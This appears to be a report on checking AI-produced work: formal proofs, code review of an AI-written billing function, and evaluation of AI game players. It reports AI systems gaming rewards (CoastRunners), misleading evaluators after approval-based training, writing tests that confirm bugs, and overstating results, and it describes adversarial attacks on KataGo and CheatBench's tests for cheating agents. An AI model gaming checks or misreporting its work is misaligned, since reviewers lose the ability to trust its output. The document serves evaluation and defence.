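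Even a one-sentence formal statement can contain a mistake. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, recount that Loeffler's first version of the Riemann hypothesis omitted the words "nor 1". The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean must have a value at every input, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one there. If that value had been zero, the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to the real hypothesis. Two other mathematicians noticed the omission. After a long calculation, Loeffler and Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, so the omission had done no harm. They warned that an AI system might one day exploit such a mistake to "prove" or "disprove" a famous conjecture by settling a trivial case.

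Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement by the time Alpöge published his proof, so computers could do most of the remaining checks. Sutherland (2026) confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the 8,322 Mathlib files in his build were identical to the official copies, so it used the definitions people had vetted. The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that an independently written kernel also checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors.

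People used several checkers because a kernel can have bugs, and a flaw in one checker is unlikely to be in all the others. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* a short spike in such bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Breitner had also written a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result a day after its release.

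On November 25 Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, and his colleagues posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. It passed the same kinds of checks. The statements a person has to read stayed exactly the same, because their length does not depend on the proof's length. But the meaning of their terms depends on Mathlib, and the two proofs use different versions of it. According to Artificial Wasteland, Sutherland compared the two builds and found that the top-level definitions matched but some lower ones differed. He had not formally checked that the two versions were equivalent.

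Other theorems leave people with far more to read. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, but the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups. Sometimes the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all, as was the case for around 38 of 290 OpenAI results that came with such code. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

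Writing formal proofs used to take too much work for most purposes. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took roughly 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI generated a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### Proofs about software

People can also use Lean to prove facts about programs, but software rarely has a specification as settled as the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have discussed since 1859. Suppose a company's specification defines a member's total as the sum of approved charges, "leaving out refunds and cancellations". The faulty refund function does that, so a proof would show that it meets the specification despite the fault.

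An incomplete specification can let a faulty function pass. For example, a proof that the total is right for every member without refunds would be valid for both the good function and the faulty one. Zietsman points out that no automatic check against a specification can reveal that the specification is wrong. People have to discover such errors by watching how the system is used and talking to those who need it.

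Verified programs also depend on parts that nobody has verified. In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs, mostly where verified code interacted with unverified components. Most applications have far fewer guarantees. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete blogging site written in Lean, with a few properties proved and the rest built by ordinary engineering. Proof is most practical for a small, critical component whose requirements people can state precisely, such as a rule that refunds never increase a total.

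### When explanations help

Most outputs come without a proof, and AI systems often offer an explanation instead. In 2023 Vasconcelos and colleagues tested when explanations reduce *overreliance*, which means accepting wrong AI advice. Across five experiments, 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer take less effort than solving the maze unaided. They saved little effort on easy mazes, and a complicated explanation could be as hard to follow as the maze was to solve. Participants also overrelied less when correct answers earned larger rewards.

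Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* draws a stricter conclusion from the wider literature, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only if it lets the person verify the answer, and that most explanations don't. For example, anyone can check a path drawn through a maze by looking at whether it crosses a wall. But a list of the factors that most influenced a medical prediction doesn't let a person verify it, since the factors can all be relevant and the prediction still wrong.

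Agents raise the same problem but give people more to check, because a single task can involve dozens of actions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how people use an agent's *trace*, its record of actions, reasoning and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of the 12, the agent estimated a youth price it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

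The researchers then compared three ways of summarising a trace. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they used a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they used a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list took longer to use. Each design was also tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the price.

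In the final study, the researchers linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the trace. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the ordinary one. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify an error with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one, though with so few people that difference could be chance. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

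The source of the tick marks may explain some of this confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. The annotations made the agent's claims easier to read but added no independent evidence. Listing the assumptions seems more promising because it shows people where to look. For example, a reviewer who reads "youth price estimated" knows to check that price on the aquarium's website.

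### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can also try to train models to give answers that are easier to check. In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI studied this with grade-school mathematics problems. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging them.

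Their remedy was a game between two models. A large "prover" wrote solutions and a smaller "verifier" judged whether they were correct. In some rounds the prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions, and in others for convincing it with wrong ones. The verifier learned to detect the deceptive solutions, and the honest ones became easier for people to check as well. However, this training improved the prover's accuracy less than training for correctness alone, and the experiment needed problems with known answers.

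Later in 2024, Wen and colleagues showed that using human approval in place of known answers to reward a model can make its mistakes harder for reviewers to catch. They trained models with rewards designed to reflect what human evaluators would approve. The models got no better at the tasks, but evaluators working under a time limit accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems.

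Another option is to let the model find an answer in any form, then rewrite it for readers. Mathematicians are now doing this with the Riemann hypothesis. Sernau's group also released a "readable edition" of about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as long as the compact one. Rubinstein has used three AI systems to draft a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory. As of its second version, the guide reduces the proof's main inequality to 13 hypotheses that it doesn't yet prove, so readers still depend on the Lean code for those steps.

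## Reviewing AI-written software step by step

Few pull requests come with a formal proof. Most come with a description, a diff and some passing tests, and a reviewer has to decide whether the code does what it should. The eight steps below follow one example, a short billing function with the same kind of fault that Dissanayake and colleagues planted in their study. The company requires that a member's total equal their approved charges minus their approved refunds. Cancellations, which record orders that members called off before paying, don't count. A coding agent submits this Python function:

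```python
def member_totals(records):
    """Return each member's total in dollars."""
    totals = {}
    for record in records:
        member = record["member"]
        if member not in totals:
            totals[member] = 0
        if record["status"] != "approved":
            continue
        if record["kind"] in ("refund", "cancellation"):
            continue
        totals[member] += record["amount"]
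    return totals
```

The function goes through the billing records one at a time. The word `continue` makes it move on to the next record, so it skips anything unapproved, then any refund or cancellation, and adds up the rest. The agent also submits three tests, all of which pass:

| **Records for one member** | **Expected total** | **Function returns** |
|---|---|---|
| Charge of $40, charge of $15 | $55 | $55 |
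| Charge of $40, unapproved charge of $9 | $40 | $40 |
| Charge of $40, cancellation of $15 | $40 | $40 |

### Step 1: Restate the requirement

Before reading the code, the reviewer writes down what it must do, in their own words and with at least one worked number. Here they might write that charges add to the total, refunds subtract from it and cancellations don't change it, so a member who pays $40 and gets $40 back has a total of $0. The number matters because a fault can go unnoticed when the wording is ambiguous. If the agent says its function "totals approved charges, excluding refunds and cancellations", a reader could take "excluding refunds" to mean subtracting them or ignoring them, but only subtracting gives $0.

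Restating the requirement also reveals unanswered questions, such as whether a total may fall below zero. But it can't show that the requirement is right. For example, if the company keeps a handling fee on each refund and the requirement omits this, the reviewer will learn about the fee only from the people who run billing.

### Step 2: Compare the size and scope with the requirement

The reviewer next looks at the list of changed files. The billing requirement calls for one function and its tests, so 13 lines is about right. If the pull request also edits the login page or replaces the payment library, the reviewer should ask the author to submit those changes separately. A change can also be too narrow. If another file computes totals for invoices and the agent hasn't updated it, members may see two different totals.

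Coding agents may be more likely than people to spread some kinds of change across several files. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, examined 1,262 fixes in which agents tried to make software faster or less wasteful. The agent revised a group of related files in 46% of them, compared with 27% in an earlier study of human fixes, though the two studies covered different projects. A change of suitable size can still be wrong, as with the faulty billing function, which is a very small change.

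### Step 3: Read the riskiest code first

A reviewer can start with the lines where an error would do the most harm or stay hidden the longest, such as those that handle money, permissions or deletion. In the billing function, this is the line that decides which kinds of record to skip. A reviewer who has just written "refunds subtract" can see the fault there, because the function skips refunds instead of subtracting them. The reviewer may also notice that the function adds every kind of record it doesn't recognise. If the company later introduces "credit" records, the function will add members' credits to their bills.

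Reading the code doesn't show what data it will receive. Another program might already store each refund as a negative charge, in which case skipping the separate refund record would be correct. Reviewers often complain of missing context like this. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, and 158 of them described AI-written changes as harder to approve than human ones. Of those 158, 40.5% mentioned missing project context and 29.1% mentioned code that looks right but isn't. Even careful readers miss errors, so a reviewer shouldn't stop at this step.

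### Step 4: Inspect the tests

For each rule in the requirement, the reviewer looks for a test that would fail if the code broke that rule. The three billing tests cover charges, approval and cancellations, but none includes a refund. Together they still run every line of the function, so a tool that measures *coverage*, the share of the code that the tests run, would report 100%.

*Mutation testing* can find such gaps automatically. A program makes small alterations to the code and runs the tests on each altered version, or *mutant*. If the tests still pass, they can't distinguish the mutant from the original. Four mutants of the billing function give these results:

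| **Alteration** | **Do the tests detect it?** |
|---|---|
| Count only unapproved records | Yes |
| Subtract charges instead of adding them | Yes |
| Stop skipping cancellations | Yes |
| Stop skipping refunds | No |

The last mutant adds refunds to the total, so a member who pays $40 and gets it all back has a total of $80. All three tests still pass, so the reviewer can see that none of them checks refunds.

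Asking the agent for a refund test can make matters worse. If the agent derives the expected result from the existing code, it will write a test in which a $40 charge and a $40 refund must give $40. The faulty function passes this test and the mutant fails it, so the *mutation score*, the share of mutants that the tests detect, rises from 75% to 100%. The new test would also fail once somebody corrected the function.

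AI models sometimes write tests that confirm a bug instead of exposing it. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, had 11 models write tests for 318 faulty pieces of Java code from real projects, and then for the corrected versions. When the models saw the faulty code, 3.84% of their tests confirmed the bug and 2.98% exposed it. When they saw the corrected code, 0.46% confirmed the bug and 8.51% exposed it. The models that wrote the most bug-exposing tests from corrected code also tended to write the most bug-confirming tests from faulty code.

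The share of tests that exposed the bug rose to 4.50% when the model first described what the code was meant to do, then wrote tests from that description without seeing the code. Adding the description but leaving the faulty code in view helped much less. The models date from 2025 and the study didn't test people, but the result is a good reason for reviewers to decide what the answer should be before they look at the code.

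Mutation testing can't expose a fault that is already in the code, because it starts from tests that all pass on the original, which excludes any test that exposes the fault (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*). They found coverage a poor guide here too. Both measures were more informative when the original code was correct and the tests were meant to catch later mistakes.

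AI-written tests can still catch bugs that existing tests miss. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests written by a model with access to the surrounding project detected 20 of 29 real past bugs in Python programs, while the existing human-written tests detected five. The comparison isn't quite even, because the human tests were general-purpose and the study was about testing at the time a developer fixes a known bug.

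A test can fail even when the code is correct. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers may write tests to confirm one specific change, and these tests can reject other correct solutions.

### Step 5: Run the code

The reviewer runs the tests on the exact version under review, then uses the function as the company would. For billing, the reviewer could run it on a copy of last month's records and compare the totals with the payments received. These checks quickly expose crashes, missing files and calls to functions that don't exist, which are easy to overlook in a diff.

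Claims about speed especially need a fresh measurement. Qi and colleagues describe a case in which the agent Devin reported cutting a calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter limit for the speed test, another approved the change, and the change was in the product 1.1 hours after Devin submitted it. Nobody reported repeating the measurement. When Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged fixes of this type, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, 3 fell short of it, and 9 brought no significant gain or made performance worse.

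A successful run tests only the situations that occur in it. For example, if nobody received a refund last month, the faulty function's totals will still match the payments.

### Step 6: Try inputs the author did not choose

One approved charge of $40 and one approved refund of $40 expose the billing fault, because the function returns $40 instead of $0. A refund still awaiting approval would not expose it, because the correct total would then be $40, which the faulty function also returns. Other inputs worth trying are an empty list, a duplicate, a very large value, the same records in a different order, and any case where two rules apply at once.

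To correct the function, replace the last three lines of the loop with these four:

```python
        if record["kind"] == "charge":
            totals[member] += record["amount"]
        elif record["kind"] == "refund":
            totals[member] -= record["amount"]
```

The reviewer then has to check the new version. Some developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they reviewed everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other things.

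A reviewer can think of only so many inputs. A *property-based test* checks a general rule on many inputs that a program generates. Writing one takes a property, a generator of valid inputs and an *oracle*, which is a way to tell whether each result is right, according to Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*. A useful property of the billing function is that adding a charge and an equal refund leaves a member's total unchanged. With Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, it looks like this:

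```python
@given(st.lists(record), st.integers(1, 1000))
def test_full_refund_cancels_charge(history, x):
    before = member_totals(history).get("Ana", 0)
    pair = [rec("Ana", "charge", x), rec("Ana", "refund", x)]
    after = member_totals(history + pair).get("Ana", 0)
    assert after == before
```

Here `record` generates random billing records, and `rec` builds one approved record. Hypothesis generates a billing history and an amount x, 100 times by default, and the last line compares Ana's total before and after a charge and a refund of x. The faulty function fails every time because it adds the charge and ignores the refund. Hypothesis then searches for the simplest failure and reports an empty history with a $1 charge and a $1 refund.

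The test can only catch faults that violate its property. The faulty function satisfies the rules that the order of records doesn't matter and that one member's records don't affect another's total. A function that returned zero for everybody would satisfy the refund rule. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) recounts an older study by Vikram and colleagues, which found that AI-written properties were often false or trivial (for example, that a function returns the right type of value).

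Newer tools find real bugs. Naziri and colleagues tested ten programs, including databases and compilers, with two AI systems that write property-based tests, and filed 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and fixed 23.

Property-based tests work best alongside ordinary example-based tests. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had Claude write both kinds for 16 faulty solutions to programming problems. Each kind exposed 11 of the faults, and together they exposed 13. The researchers had first discarded any incorrect tests, which a reviewer would have to do by hand.

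If a change is supposed to preserve behaviour, reviewers can check the new code against the old by running both versions on many generated inputs and looking for any difference in behaviour. This would be a valuable check on performance fixes, since Qi and colleagues found that 14 of their 30 merged fixes changed the software's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. It can't detect a fault that both versions share.

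### Step 7: Check security and side effects

A reviewer needs to know what the code can read, what it can change and who can call it. The billing function changes no stored data and sends nothing anywhere, but it returns every member's total. If a web page sends the whole result to the browser and displays only one line, any member with some technical knowledge can read everyone else's total. The fault would be in the page, so the reviewer has to check the code that uses the function as well as the function itself.

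The correction also allows negative totals, for instance when a refund arrives a month after the charge, and the program that collects payments may be unable to handle them.

Some security rules make good properties for generated tests to check. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* gives the example that no database command built from user input may contain unescaped special characters, which attackers use to insert their own commands. Passing such tests doesn't prove that code is secure, so code that handles logins, payments or personal data also needs a reviewer who knows how people attack such systems.

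### Step 8: Name the person who will own the code

Before approving the change, the reviewer checks that a particular person can explain it and will fix it when it breaks. For example, the reviewer can ask that person why the function skips refunds. If the only answer is that the agent wrote it that way, nobody understands the code yet.

Respondents to the survey by Rahman and colleagues worried more about unclear ownership when AI had written the code. 29.3% said it was a common reason to pause the review of AI-written changes, compared with 14.6% for human-written ones. They were also about twice as likely to want a statement like "I can explain and maintain this change" when the change was AI-written, but no more likely to want the name of a maintenance owner. Having an owner doesn't make the code correct, but in the billing example the owner will hear from the first member with a wrong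 total and will need to know where to look.

### How much evidence reviewers want

Overall, 61.1% of the respondents said they required more evidence for AI-written changes than for human ones, 27.6% required about the same and 11.3% required less. Rahman and colleagues also asked what they would do if part of a change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in time:

| **Most typical response** | **Human-written** | **AI-written** |
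|---|---|---|
| Block approval until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Blocking is the safest response for the product, but asking for specific evidence, such as a refund test, is often quicker.

Respondents were also less likely to rely mainly on tests when AI had written the change. For AI-written changes, 23.8% relied most on tests of the risky behaviour and 55.2% on reasoning through the critical cases themselves, compared with 41.0% and 28.5% for human-written changes. Yet more of them ran or inspected the tests when AI had written the code (65.0% compared with 52.1%). They seem to use tests to investigate an AI-written change without basing their final decision on the results. That fits the evidence on misguided tests, but a reviewer's reasoning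 can also be wrong, and other people can't rerun it as they can a test.

All of these figures are self-reports, and a reviewer with a long queue may act differently. Respondents answered the same questions about both kinds of change, so they could tell that the survey was comparing the two. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which labelling code changes as AI-written had no clear effect on whether the 385 developers accepted them.

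### What reviewers accept once tests pass

The same survey asked which changes people would accept without further explanation if the automatic tests passed. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, report the share who answered "likely" or "very likely":

| **Type of change** | **Human-written** | **AI-written** |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
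| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring that should not change behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login and other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap is widest for restructuring. Restructured code is supposed to behave as before on every possible input, and the tests cover only a few, so the caution seems justified. Comparing the outputs of the old and new versions on generated inputs would give these reviewers much of the evidence they lack.

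Most respondents would accept AI-written tests without further explanation. This is harder to defend, because a test that counts buggy behavior as correct can mislead every later reviewer who relies on it.

These gaps probably overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI-written changes always came second and, unlike the first question, it asked about additional *human* explanation. The respondents did not reject all AI-written code. When asked what would make them postpone or skip a review, 64.9% chose a vague AI-generated description and 51.0% chose a very large change that the author had not broken down, both of which the author can fix.

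### Passing tests and being fit to merge

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects, with automated tests that check whether a fix works. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares those test results with the judgement of people who maintain the projects.

Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the problems. Nearly all had passed the tests. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary even for code that was once good enough to merge.

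METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68%, so a model scores 50% if the maintainers would accept 34% of its patches. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the test results, and METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

Some of the patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, so this doesn't mean that half were faulty. Others passed the tests but broke other code or failed to solve the problem at all. In the billing example, the refund fault would belong in the last group.

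The study has several limits. The maintainers couldn't use the projects' usual automatic checks, and METR told them to disregard missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. The models had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually get feedback and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim the models couldn't write acceptable patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may well do better.

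### Shortcuts and when they are reasonable

Few developers have time for all eight steps on every change. One participant in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues reads and approves every line of code that will go into a larger system, but several others described taking shortcuts.

Some people treat the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did. One said, "I just look at the plan," and added that the steps in between didn't matter to them. Reviewing a plan before the work starts is an easy way to catch a wrong approach, and afterwards the plan can be used as a list of things to look for in the diff. It can't replace the diff, because an agent may not follow its plan. A plan can also be too vague to help. For example, "handle refunds and cancellations" describes both the faulty billing function and the correct one.

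Others read the test results instead of the code. One developer argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure they captured everything the product's designers wanted. Relying on test results is reasonable when someone has checked the tests' expected results against the requirements and a mistake would be easy to undo, but much less so when the agent wrote both the code and the tests and nobody has read either.

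Skimming is another common shortcut. Before submitting code, one participant skims the names and inputs of all the functions and questions any that seem unnecessary. This can reveal a missing file or a pointless function, and may be enough for a throwaway prototype. It would probably miss the billing fault, because every line of the billing function looks normal.

The riskiest shortcut is to trust the agent in areas the developer doesn't know. One participant released a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. They had read every line, but admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." That level of review may be enough for a small tool whose results are easy to check without reading the code, but code that moves money needs a reviewer who knows the language and the billing rules.

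Another participant gives the same task to two agents and feels more confident if they agree. Agreement is some evidence that the output is correct, but models can miss the same errors. All four models in Zietsman's experiment missed the error in the diagnosis codes.

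## Checking AI players, game content and cheating reports

Games have exact rules, so a program can do more of the checking than it can for most software. A *rules engine* is the part of a game that rejects illegal moves and works out the result. If an AI chess player tries to move its king into check, the engine blocks the move without anyone having to notice it. But the engine doesn't catch moves that are legal but bad, or stop an AI player from winning in a way its developers never wanted.

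### Positions with a known answer

Some games are small enough for a computer to find the right answer in every position. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player who faces one, two or three matches wins by taking them all. A player who faces four loses, because every move leaves the opponent with one, two or three. The same reasoning applied to larger piles shows that a player who faces a multiple of four loses against perfect play, and that a player who faces any other number can win. If an AI player faces six matches and takes one, a reviewer knows that it gave up a winning position, since taking two would have left four.

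Programs build chess endgame tables by the same reasoning, working backward from checkmate. A program first marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. It repeats this until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws. The reviewer looks up the positions before and after an AI's move to see whether the move changed the result. Some tables ignore the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the reviewer needs to know which rules a table follows.

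A game can be solved without finding an answer for every position. Schaeffer's team, for example, solved checkers but did not evaluate some of the positions that bad play might lead to.

Most positions in chess and Go are too complex to solve, so people evaluate them with a long search by a strong program. *CheatBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents get good results by unintended means, includes 30 chess puzzles and 20 Go positions that favour the agent. Its developers checked positions with repeated searches, but note that this doesn't prove there is only one way to win. Longer searches can also overturn earlier results. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes a database of openings on a small Go board. Most of the lines rated as draws in 2024 are still rated that way, but the ratings of some other moves have changed a lot.

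### Why a high score needs a replay

A score is useful only if it measures what people want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an AI player trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The AI player found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet the AI player scored 20% more than human players on average.

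Watching one replay of the boat would have revealed the problem, as would automatically recording whether it crossed the finish line. Someone who checked only the score would have thought the boat was racing very well. Recording finishes takes less work to repeat over thousands of races, but somebody has to think of it first. A replay can also reveal problems that nobody thought to measure.

For some AI players, a replay of the game isn't enough to catch cheating. In CheatBench's board games, the agent can open files and send requests to other programs. If it got its moves from a chess engine, every move would be legal and the game would look well played. The reviewer would have to read the log of what the agent did between moves, and would also need to know that the task was meant to test the agent's own play, because the instructions don't explicitly forbid help from an engine.

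### The flaw in KataGo

An AI player can have a serious weakness that ordinary games never reveal. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

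The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It had access to the KataGo neural network's evaluation of any position, but not to the network's internal numbers. As it improved, the researchers matched it against stronger versions of KataGo.

The first attacker exploited a scoring rule. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the rules KataGo was using, a few enemy stones left in an area can stop that area from counting as territory, even if human players would agree that the stones are doomed. The attacker left such stones in KataGo's area and got it to pass too early. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, meaning KataGo did not look ahead when choosing moves. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

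They trained a new attacker against the repaired version, and it found a flaw in KataGo's play itself. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. These results show that the attack also works on the unrepaired version. A *visit* is one step of KataGo's search, so with more visits KataGo looks further ahead.

| **KataGo's visits per move** | **Games** | **Attacker's win rate** |
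|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. More search therefore helps, but not enough to be a practical defence. The win rate from 36 wins in 50 games is also imprecise, since the true rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 84%.

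The attacker plays Go poorly, and human amateurs beat it easily. It beats KataGo only because it exploits a situation that KataGo evaluates incorrectly.

People can learn to use this attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then played without help from a computer. *Human games* records that he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot, the strongest available on a popular Go server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A top human player with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have since used the same kind of attack against four other strong Go programs.

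Beating KataGo by ordinary means is much harder. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game series against it in July 2026. He needed a two-stone advantage for his first win, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026). PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had already done so by exploiting the flaw.

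### How strong play hid the flaw

KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. If neither side knows how to attack a ring of stones, neither loses a game because of the mistake, so training does little to correct it. People had played against KataGo and used it to analyse games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before them.

A program's average win rate depends on which situations come up. Even a large sample of ordinary games will probably miss a fatal position that almost never arises in them, and even if it came up once, one loss would hardly change the average. But an opponent who can create the position on purpose may win nearly every time. A random sample of games shows how often the program fails against ordinary opponents, which can differ greatly from how often it fails against someone who deliberately exploits its weaknesses.

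KataGo's own predictions gave no early warning of these losses. In the games it lost to the attacker, it typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. Often the estimate collapsed only one move before the attacker captured the ring.

Finding the flaw took a lot of computing power. Training the ring attacker used about 14% as much as training KataGo. Some methods need less, such as MADRID. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents it as a fast way to find situations that an AI player handles badly, with no need to train an attacker first. With any method, failing to find a flaw doesn't prove there is none, because the search may not have been good enough.

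### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a version released in May 2023. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits, using a slight variation of the same attack.

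Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They trained attackers against each defended program:

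| **Defended program** | **Visits per move** | **Attacker's win rate** |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each of these attackers used a ring, though the shapes differed. Tseng and colleagues note that the differences barely matter to a human defender. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general principle.

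They found a different weakness in the December 2023 version. In the "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from capturing a stone in return. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but less often when KataGo searched more.

The defences made attacks harder but did not stop them. After the nine rounds, a new attacker that used less than 5% of the defended program's computing power won 81% of games at 512 visits, but a longer-trained version won only 4% at 4,096 visits. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two kinds of network and reduced the attack's success probability from about 70% to 24%, measured on 24 games.

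In 2023, KataGo's defence would have passed a test that used only known attacks. Checking a defence properly requires training a new attacker after the defence is finished. KataGo needs such a check again because its developers released a transformer-based network in 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that the new network plays better and misreads fewer complicated fights. The published attacks targeted older networks, so their win rates may not apply to this one. But Tseng and colleagues' result shows that using a transformer doesn't guarantee safety from ring attacks.

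### Judging play that has no score

Some game tasks have no score. In the MineRL BASALT contests, teams submitted AI agents for tasks in the building game Minecraft, such as making an attractive waterfall and photographing it. No rules engine can decide whether a waterfall is attractive, so people watched videos of two agents and chose the better one. A rating method then turned these choices into a ranking.

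*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) estimated that judging would cost about $100 per submission. The organisers therefore planned to pay for judging only at the end. Until then, teams would have to compare each other's agents, which would take an hour or two for each new round of submissions.

For the 2022 contest, 65 paid workers spent 273 hours on 3,049 comparisons, or about 5.4 minutes per comparison, according to *BEDD* (2023). They also answered questions about what each agent had achieved and which one seemed more human. Answers about achievements are easier to verify because a second person can look for the same event in the video.

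Judges had to explain their choices in writing. The organisers read the explanations and removed low-quality answers by hand, as *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) describes. This takes more time, but without it a judge could choose at random and still get paid.

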